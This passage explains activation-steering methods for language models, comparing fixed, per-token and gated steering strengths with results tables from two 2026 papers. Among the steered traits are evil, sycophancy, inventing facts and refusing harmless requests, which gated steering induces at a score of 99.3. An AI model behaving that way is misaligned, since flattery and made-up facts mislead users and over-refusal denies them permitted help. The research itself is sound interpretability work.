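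Sun and colleagues also found that vectors for the same concept stayed closely aligned from prompt to prompt, even in the version that takes the activations as input, much like the StyleCLIP mapper's edits. Small changes in direction may matter a good deal, or the gain may come partly from the vector's length, which the network can also vary. Sun and colleagues didn't test direction and length separately.

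The network computes its vector once per prompt, which adds a pass through a model up to about the size of the one being steered, but nothing for each later token. Training takes more compute. The full version was trained on about 16,000 concepts with 72 prompts each, and its performance on new concepts rose only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training concepts.

### One direction with an adjustable strength

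Varying only the coefficient, with the direction fixed, gives some of the benefit of input-dependent steering. If the coefficient can be negative, a program can push one way on most prompts and the opposite way on the anti-steerable ones. In the earlier example, the score was h₁h₂, the activations were (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and every small fixed push that raised the score at one point lowered it at the other. With direction v = (−1, 1) and coefficient α(h) = (h₁ − h₂)/2, the coefficient is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second, so both activations move to (0, 0) and both scores rise from −1 to 0.

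Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, give the clearest test of variable strength. They measured how a prompt that asks for a trait changes the model's activations, and found strong changes at some tokens and almost none at others. They then trained a direction v and a rule for its strength,

h′ = h + α max(0, w·h + b) v

to imitate those changes. For comparison, they trained directions with a constant strength on the same data. The table shows how strongly the text expressed three traits (evil, sycophancy and inventing facts), on a scale from 0 to 100. They adjusted α for each method until the text had the same coherence score, 80 out of 100.

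| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Trained direction, constant strength, one layer | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Trained direction, strength set per token, one layer | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| Trained directions, constant strength, all layers | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Trained directions, strength set per token, all layers | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

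On the two Llama models, training the fixed direction brought a much larger gain than varying its strength. Varying the strength added about 10 to 12 points when the vectors acted at one layer and almost nothing when they acted at all layers. This may be because later layers can correct for a push in the wrong place. Heyman and Vandeputte found that after a constant push, activations in later layers moved closer to those produced by prompting.

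The gap looks much larger in their results on formatting instructions. With vectors trained on example answers and added at one layer, Gemma 2 9B followed 13.4% of the instructions at constant strength and 66.1% with the strength set for each token. But in this test they fixed α at 1 instead of tuning it, and the constant vector may have been too weak, since it barely improved on the unsteered model's 11.4%.

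In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues kept the difference in means as the direction at every layer and trained only a gate for its strength, α(h) = w·h + b. They tested nine models on 23 attributes, nine of which were languages to reply in. The scores below are averages over the models, on a scale from 0 to 100. For languages and styles, the scores combine success with relevance to the question.

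| Attribute | Prompting | Constant strength | Gated strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 93.0 | 74.0 | 91.0 |
| Arabic | 93.0 | 64.1 | 86.1 |
| English | 88.7 | 92.1 | 85.7 |
| Humour | 83.9 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 95.0 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| Informal style | 41.5 | 48.1 | 15.4 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 73.2 | 69.4 | 99.3 |
| Average of all 23 | 80.3 | 74.8 | 84.1 |

The gate outscored the constant vector on 20 of the 23 attributes. On informal style, the constant vector did better on eight of the nine models, so one bad run doesn't explain the gate's failure there. On Gemma 2 9B, the constant vector scored 76.8 and the gate scored 1.1.

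All of the gain must come from steering strength, but not necessarily from adapting it to the context. The constant baseline used one coefficient for every layer, chosen by a simple search. The gates were trained on 60 example answers per attribute, and each layer had its own b, which can set a different strength there even if w is zero. A fixed vector with a trained strength at each layer would have been a closer comparison. The gates also needed a penalty during training to keep them near the best constant strength. Without it, their average on Llama 3.2 3B fell from 78.6 to 75.3, about the same as the constant vector's 75.2.

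Gates helped most when Gurgurov and colleagues steered towards a language and a behaviour at once. Using the same directions each time, the average score was 49.6 with two constant vectors, 64.8 with two separately trained gates and 82.5 with gates trained together. On general-knowledge tests of two Llama models, accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 41.6% with two constant vectors and 63.9% with the jointly trained gates.

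K-Steering scored 43.2 in this comparison, below the constant vectors. But Gurgurov and colleagues ran it with a linear classifier, without the hidden layers that make the steering direction depend on the input.
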